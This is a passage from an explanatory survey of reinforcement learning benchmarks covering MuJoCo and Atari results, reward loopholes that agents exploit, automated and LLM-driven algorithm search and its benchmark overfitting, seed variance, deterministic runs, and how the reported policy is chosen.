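| Ant | 10 million | 2,072 | 2,500 | 200 | 0 |

Mania and colleagues read the values for the deep methods from graphs, so these are approximate. ARS beat TRPO on all four tasks and DDPG on three, but SAC scored more than twice as high as ARS on HalfCheetah. In a separate comparison after one million steps, ARS beat PPO on three tasks but scored only 894 on Walker2d, against about 3,500 for PPO. It is therefore fair to call ARS "competitive", though it did not match the best deep method on every task. Mania and colleagues had also tuned ARS on the same three seeds used for these comparisons. When they tried 100 new seeds, ARS succeeded about 70%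 of the time on most tasks and only 20% of the time on Walker2d.

Mania and colleagues also found a problem with the rewards. Humanoid, a simulated person, earns 5 points for every time step without a fall. If it stands still for 1,000 time steps, it gets 5,000 points, minus a small penalty for effort. Other researchers had treated 2,500 or 5,280 points as success at walking, so Humanoid could pass the lower threshold without moving. ARS often learned to stand still until Mania and colleagues removed the 5-point bonus during training.

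They suspect that the designers added the bonus to help policies that choose actions partly at random, since such policies keep the robot moving anyway. If so, the designers wrote the reward with one family of algorithms in mind, and a researcher who tried random search without changing the reward might have concluded that the method did not work.

### Two versions of Hopper

Hopper, the one-legged robot, has two popular versions that run on MuJoCo, one in OpenAI Gym and the other in the DeepMind Control Suite. A Gym episode ends when the robot falls, whereas a DeepMind episode lasts 1,000 steps, and a fallen robot gets no reward until it stands up. DeepMind's robot also has an extra joint, and its reward at each step is between 0 and 1.

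Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024), in *Can we hop in general?*, ran algorithms on the Gym and DeepMind versions of Hopper with 30 seeds. All the algorithms were introduced in papers that used the Gym version. On that version, MBPO and ALM, which learn a model of the environment as SimPLe does, performed as well as SAC or better. On DeepMind's version, SAC performed poorly but learned something, while MBPO and ALM earned no reward. A researcher who used only the DeepMind version might therefore have dropped learned models, even though the Gym results gave reason to develop them further.

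Voelcker and colleagues then removed early termination from the Gym version to test whether it explained the reversal. MBPO did much worse, but SAC and ALM did about as well as before, so there must be other causes. TD-MPC2, a later algorithm that also uses a learned model, does well on DeepMind's Hopper, so learned models can succeed there.

They also tested DIAYN, an algorithm designed to learn easily distinguished behaviours without a reward from the task. Its inventors had shown it learning various ways of hopping in the Gym version, but in the DeepMind version it learned to freeze in different poses. Still poses are easy to tell apart, and the robot has no need to keep its balance because the DeepMind version lacks Gym's rule that ends an episode after a fall. So a seemingly minor rule of the benchmark was partly responsible for the hopping that readers would have credited to the algorithm.

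This study covers only one robot, so it can't show how often rankings reverse across MuJoCo. Still, if rankings can differ this much between two tasks with the same name and goal, an algorithm's win on one is weak evidence of how well it controls walking robots in general.

### Trained agents on altered Atari games

Most Atari researchers train and test an agent on the same game. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, changed the games after training to see what the agents had learned. In Pong, the computer opponent follows the ball up and down, so its paddle shows roughly where the ball is, and earlier work had found that agents use the paddle as a guide. Blüml and colleagues edited the console's memory so that the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. The ball moves as before, but the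 agent can no longer use the opponent's paddle to locate it.

They made many such changes, most of which shouldn't make a game harder for a person. In one version of Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, all the cars are stopped. About 130 volunteers practised an original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played 15 minutes of the original and 15 minutes of an altered version. Their scores were higher on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games. Scores fell most clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the alteration was a new maze.

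The agents had trained on the original games for 200 million frames with sticky actions, and most did much worse on the altered games. Even IMPALA, the deep-learning agent that did best on them, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games, although its average across a wider set of altered games was still above the human reference score. Sticky actions prevented agents from memorising sequences of moves, but not from relying on clues that were reliable only in the original game.

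The comparison with people is not quite fair. The volunteers had practised for almost half an hour before they played the altered games, so some of their improvement may be due to practice. They also knew what cars and roads are, whereas an agent trained only on moving cars had no reason to learn how to respond to stationary ones. Neither point explains why an agent fails at Pong when the opponent moves less. It probably fails because the benchmark never penalised it for tracking the wrong object.

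Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), in *JAXtari*, rewrote more than 45 Atari games so that researchers can change the rules directly in the code. PPO agents trained on the unmodified versions of 15 games again tended to do worse on modified ones. The rewritten games also run much faster. An agent can train for 100 million steps in under an hour on one GPU, which removes one practical reason for testing on only a few games or for a short time. According to Delfosse and colleagues, the ALE is still the most widely used benchmark in reinforcement learning.

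Castro thinks the Atari benchmark should remain in use, but for a different purpose. Agents already play most of the games well, so we learn little from a slightly higher average score. But reviewers know the games and can judge whether a result is surprising. Castro also values the games' variety and independent origin, which is why Bellemare and colleagues chose them. Researchers can also extend the games, as they did with the continuous joystick and the altered versions.

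Castro recommends that researchers tune on some games and test on others, report results for each game, state exactly which settings they used, and try to explain why an algorithm does well on some games and badly on others. Castro helped build Dopamine and the continuous joystick, and so has a stake in Atari's future, but the argument does not depend on that. The experiments on life loss and frame skipping show what researchers can still learn from Atari. A weakness of the argument is that familiarity with the games may not help anyone predict how an algorithm will perform elsewhere. Voelcker and colleagues argue that researchers still lack measurable properties for identifying which other problems a benchmark represents.

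### Would smaller tasks have led to the same conclusions?

In *Revisiting Rainbow*, Obando-Ceron and Castro (2020) tried to find out what would have happened if Rainbow's developers had not used Atari. They estimate that testing Rainbow properly takes 34,200 GPU hours, with five runs of about five days each on each of 57 games. Few university laboratories can afford this. Yet in Obando-Ceron and Castro's experience, getting a new method into a major machine-learning conference is quite difficult without results on Atari or a MuJoCo-based suite.

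"Revisiting Rainbow" repeated the Rainbow study on four small tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games on a 10-by-10 grid. Training an agent on any of the four small tasks took at most two hours on an ordinary processor. The study tested each of Rainbow's six improvements individually, by adding it to DQN and by removing it from the complete Rainbow.

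As on Atari, the combination of all six improvements worked best overall. But the results differed for distributional learning, which makes the network estimate the whole range of possible future rewards instead of just their average. Hessel and colleagues had found it useful on Atari. On the smaller tasks, adding it to DQN sometimes lowered the returns, as in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a double pendulum. Removing it from Rainbow sometimes raised them. Researchers who used only these tasks might still have arrived at something like Rainbow, but they would have had less reason to pursue distributional learning.

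Because these experiments needed little computing power, Obando-Ceron and Castro could also question the Huber loss, which researchers had been copying from the original DQN. A loss function determines how heavily a network's errors count, and the Huber loss gives large errors less weight than the squared error does. DQN also used RMSProp as its optimizer, the rule that turns errors into changes to the network's weights. Obando-Ceron and Castro used a newer optimizer, Adam. With Adam, the squared error worked much better than the Huber loss on all their small tasks, and plain DQN sometimes beat the full Rainbow.

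They then compared the two combinations on 60 full-size Atari games, with five runs each. Adam with the squared error did better on the great majority of them. With RMSProp, the Huber loss tended to do better, so Mnih and colleagues' original choice was reasonable at the time. It became a handicap for DQN only once there was a better optimizer. Anyone who compares a new algorithm that uses Adam with the old DQN scores may therefore credit the algorithm with an improvement that comes from the optimizer.

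Obando-Ceron and Castro's study is the closest any of these histories comes to an experiment on the benchmark's influence. However, all six improvements had already succeeded on Atari before the study tested them elsewhere. It can therefore show whether researchers would have kept these ideas if they had worked on other tasks, but not whether they would have thought of them or what they would have invented instead. Obando-Ceron and Castro acknowledge that revisiting a discovery is much easier than making it.

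The other cases have a similar gap, since there is no record of the algorithms that researchers gave up because they did badly on Atari. It is also hard to tell whether Atari led researchers to favour Q-learning or whether the preference came first. Atari's joystick commands suit Q-learning, but researchers who already favoured it would have looked for tasks with a small set of actions anyway. The success of linear policies shows that the MuJoCo tasks were too easy to justify deep networks, but it doesn't show that harder tasks would have led researchers away from deep networks. DeepMind's Hopper, for example, is harder for several algorithms, and SAC, a deep method, did better on it than two of its rivals.

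Randomly assigning human researchers to different benchmarks would be too expensive, but a program that proposes and tests algorithms makes a similar experiment possible on a small scale.

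## Letting a computer search for algorithms on different benchmarks

A computer program can search for new algorithms on one benchmark and then repeat the search on another. If the search procedure and computing budget stay the same, any consistent difference between the resulting algorithms must come from the benchmark.

A full experiment would search on benchmark A and on benchmark B, then test each resulting algorithm on both. If benchmarks steer the search, each algorithm should have a home advantage:

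home advantage = (A's algorithm − B's algorithm, tested on A) + (B's algorithm − A's algorithm, tested on B)

Suppose A's algorithm scores 0.9 on A and 0.6 on B, while B's algorithm scores 0.8 on A and 0.7 on B. Each algorithm leads by 0.1 on its own benchmark, so the home advantage is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. If A's algorithm were better by 0.1 on both benchmarks, the home advantage would be 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.

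### How a program can learn a learning rule

A learning rule turns an agent's experience into changes to its network. People wrote DQN's rule by hand. Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, replaced the hand-written rule with a neural network, which they called Learned Policy Gradient or LPG, and trained it as follows:

1. The program starts 960 agents in parallel, each with new random weights and a task drawn from a fixed set.
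2. Each agent acts in its task. LPG receives the rewards, the probabilities of the chosen actions and the agent's own predictions, and puts out targets for the agent's policy and predictions.
3. The agent adjusts its weights towards these targets.
4. After five such updates, the program works out how slightly different weights in LPG would have changed the agents' returns. It then shifts LPG's weights in the direction that raises the average return.
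5. When an agent reaches the end of its training, a new one replaces it, and the cycle continues for about ten billion steps in total.

Steps 2 and 3 are ordinary reinforcement learning, and step 4 is the outer loop that trains the rule. LPG never receives the screen or the identity of an action, so researchers can use the finished rule in tasks with different images and controls.

### Searching on toy tasks

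Oh and colleagues searched for an algorithm, LPG, on 15 toy tasks. In ten of them, the agent collects objects on a small grid. In the other five, its first choice determines the reward at the end of a chain of steps. LPG beat A2C, a standard hand-designed algorithm, on most of these tasks. On Atari, LPG trailed A2C overall, although it won on a few games and exceeded human scores on 14 of 57. LPG may have an advantage on the tasks used in its search, but A2C did not come from the same search, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the tasks. Oh and colleagues also chose the final version of LPG and its hyperparameters by their results on two Atari games, Breakout and Boxing, so Atari was not entirely unseen.

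They also compared rules from three sets of toy tasks and found that larger sets led to better results on Atari. Jackson, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design*, objected that the sets differed in both the number and the kind of tasks. They therefore ran the LPG search on random grid levels, varying only the number of levels, and tested the rules on MinAtar, the simplified Atari games. More levels gave better rules. When they then varied the kind of level, five levels designed by hand to pose known difficulties, such as delayed rewards, produced a better rule than 64 random ones.

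This is good evidence that the choice of tasks affects the quality of the rule. It is weaker evidence that the choice steers the search toward a particular kind of rule, because Jackson and colleagues did not test whether each rule did best on the kind of level used to find it.

They also had the program choose levels during the search, favouring those on which A2C did much better than the learned rule. The resulting rule did better than LPG on 39 Atari games and worse on 17. It still did not perform as well as the best hand-designed algorithms.

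### Different tasks, similar ideas

*Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Co-Reyes and Miao, 2021) describes a program that searches for loss functions written as readable formulas rather than as neural networks, whose weights do not show what kind of rule the network has learned. The program keeps a population of about 300 loss functions, trains agents with each one, and makes random changes to the more successful ones. It found good candidates after 20,000 to 50,000 changes, which took about three days.

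The accompanying research paper, also called *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2021), reports two searches that started from DQN, each on a different set of three small tasks. One set included landing a spacecraft, and the other consisted of grid puzzles, some with keys and doors. The searches produced two different formulas. The simpler one, DQNReg, adds a penalty to DQN's squared error:

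loss = (target − Q)² + k × Q

Here Q is the Q-value of the chosen action, and k sets the size of the penalty. The other formula, DQNClipped, lowers Q only when it becomes too large.

The formulas differ, but both prevent the network from overestimating future rewards. People working with Atari had already found this problem and corrected it in Rainbow. When Co-Reyes and Miao's program started without DQN, it rediscovered temporal-difference learning, the principle behind DQN's updates. Similarly, LPG's predictions came to contain estimates of future reward, although nobody had specified what they should mean. These results favour the simpler explanation that good ideas succeed on any reasonable benchmark, at least for the most basic ideas in reinforcement learning.

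Co-Reyes and Miao report that both formulas consistently appear when the search starts from DQN. The tasks may therefore have had little to do with which search produced which formula, so the two formulas are not clear evidence that the benchmarks steered the search.

### DiscoRL: Atari alone or a wider set

In *disco rl* (2025), Oh, Kemaev and colleagues scaled up this kind of search at Google DeepMind. They used their method, DiscoRL, to find two rules. Disco57 came from 57 Atari games. For Disco103, they added ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of tasks in three-dimensional worlds.

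A reader's summary, *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), reports an interquartile mean of 13.86 for Disco57 on Atari, where 1 is the human reference score. No earlier hand-designed rule scored as high. Disco57 also worked on ProcGen and DMLab-30, which its search had not used. Oh and colleagues tested both rules on three benchmarks that neither search had used: Crafter, a survival game; NetHack, a dungeon game; and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. They report that both rules performed well and that searching on a wider set of benchmarks produced stronger rules.

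Disco57 did not fail on benchmarks other than Atari, which suggests that Atari did not steer the search towards tricks that work only there. But Disco103's search set was both larger and more varied, so comparing the two rules cannot separate the effect of size from that of variety. The comparison also lacked a rule found on ProcGen alone, which we would need to measure how much a rule gains from being tested on the benchmark it was found on.

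Gaspard (2026) makes a rough version of that comparison in *GREMLIN*. Gaspard ran a smaller DiscoRL search on 16 artificial games, in which random neural networks determine what happens and what earns reward. The table compares the resulting rule, GREMLIN, with Disco103, DQN and an untrained rule on six games made by people. Each number is the average return of five small agents after four million steps. On the four Atari games, the agents received the console's memory rather than the screen.

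| Task | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Q*bert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

GREMLIN beat Disco103 on nine of its own 16 games but on only one of these six. We would expect this pattern from a home advantage, but it could also be chance. If GREMLIN's ten wins were spread at random over the 22 games, it would win at most one of these six about 12% of the time. The result also comes from a single search, with only two agents per rule on each artificial game.

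Disco103 did hardly better than the untrained rule on Breakout, which is surprising because Breakout was one of its search tasks. DiscoRL had used large agents that learned from images, and trained them for much longer. A search may therefore fit a rule to a type of agent and a length of training as well as to a set of games.

### Asking language models to invent algorithms

Language models can also search for algorithms by proposing code and reading the test results. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, compared this with training a neural network to serve as the rule. In one experiment, they searched for a replacement for the part of PPO that discourages large changes to the policy, using either the simulated robot Ant or MinAtar. They then tested the replacements they found on both and on other tasks.

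The language model's functions did worse than the neural networks on the search tasks but better on new ones. Changing the benchmark from Ant to MinAtar made little difference to the functions it proposed, which stayed close to PPO, its starting point. In a second experiment, on optimizers, a neural network did well on the MinAtar search tasks but overfitted to them. The language model's proposal stayed very close to Adam, the standard optimizer, and did better on new tasks, helped by a learning rate tuned separately for each task. Goldie and colleagues ran each search only once, but the results suggest that a freer search fits its benchmark more closely.

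*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on 140 problems from 12 areas of machine learning, including 13 from reinforcement learning. In each problem, the AI system has to invent a better version of one component, such as the loss function, and may change nothing else. It can read the code of at least three strong human-designed methods. In the main experiment, it gets 20 actions, including at most three test runs. Limits on network size prevent it from winning simply by using a larger network.

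Every invention must work in at least three settings, such as different datasets or environments. On each measure, the worst human method scores 0 and the best scores 50. The final score is the geometric mean over the settings, which penalises uneven results. For example, a method that scores 50, 50 and 10 gets (50 × 50 × 10)^(1/3) ≈ 29, whereas its ordinary average would be about 37.

| | Reinforcement learning | Average of 12 areas |
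|---|---|---|
| Best human method | 35.2 | 42.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.2 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.9 | 34.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 13.1 | 23.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.4 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.4 | 26.3 |

Companies have since released stronger models, so these scores are already dated. The best human method can score below 50 when different methods win in different settings, and its score was lowest in reinforcement learning. This suggests that the choice of setting matters especially there, though with only 13 problems the difference may be due to chance.

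Lyu and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether invented algorithms carry over to new settings. They marked one setting in each problem as unlike the others. For most models, the gap between that setting and the rest shrank from the first proposal to the final one, so the improvements were not specific to the familiar settings. In another experiment, they hid one of three settings from the systems and let them search for much longer, either by evolving a population of programs or by retraining the language model on its results. Scores fell in the hidden setting even though they held steady or rose in the visible ones.

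A wider range of tasks may help. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, built a generator of algorithm-discovery problems. In one example, an AI agent develops a loss function and a network on Ant and Freeway, which are then tested on two hidden tasks. They had a second language model improve the agent's instructions over 30 rounds, using between 1 and 30 different problems. They then rated the agent's algorithms on new problems with Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons.

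| Problems used to improve the instructions | Rating on visible datasets | Rating on hidden datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 955 | 965 |
| 5 | 1063 | 978 |
| 10 | 935 | 991 |
| 30 | 1047 | 1067 |

Ratings on hidden datasets rose with the number of problems, but ratings on visible datasets did not follow this pattern. Someone who looked only at the visible datasets would have chosen the instructions from five problems, which did much worse on hidden datasets than those from 30 problems.

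### Does a search program isolate the effect of the score?

Career concerns and peer review, the social part of the feedback loop, do not affect a search program, so they cannot explain why it overfits to its benchmark. The hidden-setting results therefore show that selection by score is enough to produce methods that fit the benchmark too closely.

But people's preferences still influence the search. Co-Reyes and Miao seeded theirs with DQN, and Jackson and colleagues used A2C to pick levels. Oh and colleagues chose the form of LPG's predictions partly because distributional learning had been successful. Obando-Ceron and Castro found that distributional learning was less reliable on small tasks than on Atari, so even a search that used only toy tasks may have been influenced by Atari. Language models are influenced even more by the field's history, since they were trained on text that people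 wrote. Experts who examined the MLS-Bench submissions found that the systems mostly recombined parts of the human methods they had been shown.

The size of the effect may not carry over to human researchers either. Disco57 needed about 34 billion steps of play to reach its best version, and a program that tests so many small changes can exploit a benchmark more thoroughly than a person. Researchers can also recognise a trick that works only on one game and decide not to use it.

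None of these studies ran several searches on each of two benchmarks and tested every resulting rule on both. Without repeated searches, a difference between two rules may come from the random numbers used in the search rather than from the benchmark. The experiment need not take much compute. Jackson and colleagues' program completes a search on grid levels in three hours on one GPU, so ten searches on each of two sets of levels would take about 60 GPU-hours, plus the time needed to test the rules.

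## Repeating a training run with a different random seed

Repeated runs matter as much for a single algorithm as for a search program. Training the same agent again with a new seed gives a different policy and usually a different return. How much the returns vary determines whether a handful of runs can show which of two algorithms is better.

Islam, Henderson and colleagues (2017) studied how well TRPO and DDPG results reproduce in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*. They found that the policy network's design could significantly change both algorithms' results, and that published results for the same baseline varied widely.

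Several of the same researchers then ran a larger study, *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017). People often date it to 2018, when it appeared at a conference. The study tested TRPO, DDPG, PPO and ACKTR, which limits the size of each policy update much as TRPO does. Most experiments used the MuJoCo tasks Hopper and HalfCheetah. Each result was an average over five runs of about two million steps, with the same five seeds for every algorithm.

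### Ten identical TRPO runs

In their best-known experiment, Henderson and colleagues trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the seed. They randomly split the runs into two groups of five and plotted each group's average return during training. The two curves were clearly different. A t-test, which compares the gap between two averages with the spread inside each group, gave p = 0.0016. If the curves had been labeled as two different algorithms, most readers would have concluded that one was better.

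A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if both groups come from the same source. Here they did come from the same source, so the result is a false alarm. Either the random split was extremely unlucky or the test made the evidence look stronger than it was. There are good reasons to suspect the test:

- There are only 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five. Even the most extreme division would come up by chance once in 126 times, which corresponds to p ≈ 0.008. A test can give a smaller value only by making further assumptions, such as that returns follow a normal distribution.
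- Henderson and colleagues describe the result as an average over the whole of training. Neighbouring points on a learning curve are not independent, because a run that is ahead after a million steps will probably still be ahead a few thousand steps later. However many points the test uses, there are still only ten independent runs.
- They also report a t-value of −9.09. In a single test of five runs against five, that would give p ≈ 0.00002 rather than 0.0016. The two numbers are therefore probably averages of many separate tests, and an average p-value has no simple meaning.

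So we should not conclude that such a gap appears only once in about 600 attempts. We also cannot tell from a single split how often someone would draw the wrong conclusion from five seeds.

PPO's average return on HalfCheetah over five runs was 2,201, with a standard error (the typical error of such an average) of 323. If someone repeated the experiment with five new seeds, the gap between the old and new averages would have a standard deviation of about 323 × √2 ≈ 457 points, or a fifth of PPO's return. A 10% improvement would be very hard to detect with so few runs.

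Differences between random seeds distort results more when researchers average only their best runs. Henderson and colleagues listed seven earlier papers. Five averaged between three and nine runs, and the other two averaged only the best few of a larger number. If a researcher trains ten agents and averages the best three, the result will typically be about 1.07 standard deviations too high. For PPO on HalfCheetah, that would add roughly 770 points.

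### The order of the algorithms on four tasks

Henderson and colleagues also compared the four algorithms on Walker2d and on Swimmer, a simulated snake-like robot in a fluid. The table shows average returns, with 95% bootstrap confidence intervals in brackets. A bootstrap confidence interval is a range of plausible averages, calculated by resampling the observed runs many times.

| Task | DDPG | ACKTR | PPO | TRPO |
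|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,037 (3,664–6,574) | 3,888 (2,288–5,131) | 3,043 (1,920–4,165) | 1,255 (999–1,464) |
| Hopper | 1,632 (607–2,370) | 2,546 (1,875–3,217) | 2,715 (2,589–2,847) | 2,965 (2,854–3,076) |
| Walker2d | 1,582 (901–2,174) | 2,285 (1,246–3,235) | 2,926 (2,514–3,361) | 3,072 (2,957–3,183) |
| Swimmer | 31 (21–46) | 50 (42–55) | 107 (101–118) | 214 (141–287) |

DDPG came first on HalfCheetah and last on the other three tasks, where the whole order was reversed (Kendall's τ = −1). Many of the confidence intervals overlap, so the order of neighbouring algorithms is uncertain. On Walker2d, for example, ACKTR's average return was 44% higher than DDPG's, but the confidence interval for this difference ran from 81% lower to 112% higher. The reversal between DDPG and TRPO is much clearer, since a t-test found them significantly different on every task.

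Henderson and colleagues attribute the reversal to how stable the robots are. DDPG explores by adding noise to its actions. HalfCheetah is hard to knock off balance, but on Hopper the noise can make the robot fall, which ends the episode. DDPG often learned only to keep Hopper upright until the time limit, which earns a bonus of about 1,000 points without much hopping.

The returns also may not show what an agent has learned. On Swimmer, an agent can earn about 130 points by curling up and flailing, so PPO's 107 points are not evidence that it learned to swim, even if its learning curve rises steadily. Henderson and colleagues recommend showing videos of the trained agent alongside its returns.

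### Networks and programs

Network size affected returns as much as the choice of algorithm did. Henderson and colleagues compared two policy networks, one with two layers of 64 units and a larger one with layers of 400 and 300 units. On HalfCheetah, the larger network raised DDPG's return from 4,198 to 5,579 but lowered PPO's from 2,201 to −1,180. On Hopper, it lowered PPO's return from 2,790 to 61.

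With the larger network, each update changed PPO's policy about 34 times as much, by a standard measure of the difference between two policies. PPO would probably have needed a lower learning rate or a tighter limit on its updates. A researcher who gave every algorithm the same large network to be fair would therefore have made PPO look useless.

DDPG was sensitive to the scale of the rewards. Earlier researchers had often multiplied all rewards by 0.1 during training. Henderson and colleagues found that the best factor depended on the task, and that DDPG failed to learn on HalfCheetah with factors below 0.01.

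They then ran three programs for TRPO with settings that were meant to be the same.

| TRPO program | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Original code by Schulman and colleagues | 1,939 | 2,674 |
| rllab, by Duan and colleagues | 834 | 1,303 |
| OpenAI Baselines | 205 | 2,828 |

The OpenAI program performed worst of the three on HalfCheetah and best on Hopper. Anyone trying to beat TRPO on HalfCheetah could have made this much easier, perhaps unknowingly, by choosing that program as the baseline.

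The settings were not identical, though. The rllab program predicted future rewards with a linear function, whereas the other two used a neural network. The earlier comparison of tasks also gives TRPO a return of 1,255 on HalfCheetah, apparently using the same OpenAI program that scored 205 here. The standard errors are a few hundred points or less, so chance is unlikely to explain that gap, and some setting probably differed between the two experiments. The table shows that TRPO results from different programs may not be comparable, but it does not identify which differences in the code were responsible. Later researchers investigated that by changing one detail at a time.

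### Randomness that the seed does not control

Using the same seed twice does not always produce the same run. Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wrote a version of DQN that let them control each source of randomness separately. They used different seeds for the starting weights, the exploratory moves and the draws from memory, and set the GPU to perform deterministic calculations. When they held every source of randomness fixed, five runs on Breakout produced identical network weights.

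They then let one source vary at a time, again with five runs of 20 million steps each. The table gives the standard deviation between runs as a percentage of the average score. "Best" refers to each run's highest-scoring policy at any of its regular tests.

| What varied between runs | Average final score | Spread of final scores | Spread of best scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 146.7 | 0% | 0% |
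| GPU calculations | 126.5 | 12% | 6% |
| Draws from memory | 132.8 | 7% | 21% |
| Exploratory moves | 126.9 | 17% | 11% |
| Sticky actions in the game | 29.0 | 38% | 26% |
| Starting weights | 108.6 | 44% | 24% |

The GPU result is the most surprising, because those five runs had the same seeds and performed the same calculations. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00 after rounding, and adding 0.004 again still gives 1.00. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total then rounds to 1.01. GPUs do many calculations at once and, by default, may combine the results in a different order each time.

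These differences are tiny and took tens of thousands of steps to make the agents choose different actions. After that, the agents' experiences diverged more and more.

The percentages are rough because each row has only five runs. The draws from memory had the smallest effect on the final scores but one of the largest on the best scores, mainly because of one unusually good network. Nagarajan and colleagues found that starting weights caused significantly more variation in final scores than GPU calculations did, but only at a lenient significance threshold of 10%. They could not tell whether starting weights mattered more than exploratory moves. The runs with sticky actions used a harder version of the game and a slightly different test, so their percentage is not directly comparable with the others.

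Nagarajan and colleagues also ran one deterministic program on two computers with different GPUs, operating systems and library versions. Each computer repeated its own results exactly, but the two learning curves differed. To reproduce a run exactly, researchers may therefore need the original hardware and software as well as the code and seed.

An exactly repeatable score can also be unrepresentative. With its randomness fully controlled, the program always scored 146.7, but it averaged 126.5 with ordinary GPU calculations. Controlling randomness still helps researchers find bugs and check each other's numbers.

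### Repeated runs in 2026

Simulators can add randomness of their own. In many robotics set-ups, the agent and the simulated robot run as separate programs that exchange messages. If a message arrives late, the agent's action applies to a situation that has already changed, and the delay varies from run to run.

Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026) removed this problem in *GzDRL* by putting the agent and the simulator in a single program. They used PPO to train a simulated drone to hover. Five runs with the same seed produced identical networks at every checkpoint and a final return of 18.43. Five runs with different seeds averaged 18.08, with a standard deviation of 1.27, about 7% of the mean.

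Haridevan and colleagues fixed the environment's own seed, the settings and the hardware, so the 7% leaves out some of the variation another laboratory would encounter. It also comes from five runs on one task. Henderson and colleagues' results for PPO on HalfCheetah imply a standard deviation of about 33% of the average return, so 7% is not a general estimate of how much PPO varies.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, accidentally measured the variation between repeated experiments. They trained simulated cars with a version of PPO that penalises collisions, plus a bonus from a model that judges whether an image shows safe driving. They then trained a second set of agents to test a change to the bonus, but later found that the change had not taken effect, so both sets had used the same method and settings.

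They measured the share of test episodes in which collision costs exceeded four times the permitted budget. On the hardest driving task, this catastrophe rate was 19.4% in the first set of ten runs and 27.6% in the second set of five. Even for the four seeds that both sets used, the rates differed by 11.5 percentage points.

Repeating a seed did not control all the randomness in Tetteh and Fleming's experiment. They kept the traffic the same when testing the agents, but during training the simulator generated traffic at random, independently of the seed. Their result is therefore compatible with the identical runs of the hovering drone.

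The difference between the two sets is nearly as large as the improvement Tetteh and Fleming were trying to measure. Agents without the bonus had a catastrophe rate of 31.6%, so the bonus appears to have reduced the rate by 12.2 percentage points in the first set but only 4.0 points in the second. Tetteh and Fleming conclude that the bonus probably helped on this task but that they cannot say precisely how much. Their confidence interval for the reduction runs from 3.2 to 21.8 points.

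They also found that a simulator reused for several test episodes kept some information from earlier ones, so the order of the tests could affect the results. They solved this by starting a new simulator for each episode. In another simulator, Bullet Safety-Gym, setting the seed did not reproduce the robot's starting situation, so they could not test two agents under matching conditions. Researchers who report their seeds may therefore wrongly believe that an experiment is repeatable.

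### Choosing which policy to report

Results also vary within a run. Every update produces a new policy, which may be worse than the one before, and the researcher has to decide which policy's return to report.

Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, investigated how much this choice matters. They trained PPO with 30 seeds on each of seven tasks, using a popular software library and settings that other people had already tuned. They then tested the policies from each run on 500 starting positions per task, which is far more testing than researchers normally do. To measure how far the latest policy had fallen behind the best one so far, they calculated

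shortfall = (best return − latest return) / (best return − average return so far)

Suppose the best policy so far earns 3,000, the latest earns 2,600, and the average over all policies so far is 2,000. The latest policy is 400 below the best and the average is 1,000 below it, so the shortfall is 400/1,000 = 0.4. If the latest policy is no better than average, the shortfall is 1.

The median shortfall was 0.02 on LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, but 0.23 on Hopper, 0.32 on HalfCheetah and 0.44 on Walker2d. On Walker2d, the latest policy had typically lost almost half of the best policy's lead over the average.

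Echevarrieta and colleagues compared three common ways to choose a policy:

- Take the last one, which is the default in the library they used.
- Take the one with the highest average return over recent training episodes.
- Test policies regularly in separate episodes and take the one with the highest test score. In this study, the tests added about 20% to the number of steps.

Choosing a policy by separate tests worked best. Excluding ties, it gave a better policy than the default rule in 66% of cases when the shortfall was below 0.25, in 95% when it was between 0.25 and 0.75, and in every case when it was higher. Choosing by training returns was not much better than the default. An average over 50 recent training episodes mixes the results of several policies, so it can miss a short-lived peak.

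The loss from using a simple rule was usually modest. Echevarrieta and colleagues also rated the chosen policies on a scale from the worst policy in the run (0) to the best (1). They divided training into three stages, and the median rating was above 0.75 in 61 of the 63 combinations of rule, task and stage. This scale makes the loss look smaller than the shortfall does, because the worst policy is often an untrained one. In the example above, if the worst policy earned nothing, the latest policy would have a rating of 2,600/3,000 ≈ 0.87 despite its shortfall of 0.4.

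Reporting the best policy creates a different problem if researchers use the same test scores to choose it and to evaluate it. Nagarajan and colleagues tested each agent 80 times during training. If an agent's scores varied only by chance around a constant true ability, the highest of 80 would be about 2.4 standard deviations too high on average. Researchers can avoid this by testing the chosen policy again in new episodes. Echevarrieta and colleagues did so, so lucky test scores cannot explain the advantage of separate tests in their study.

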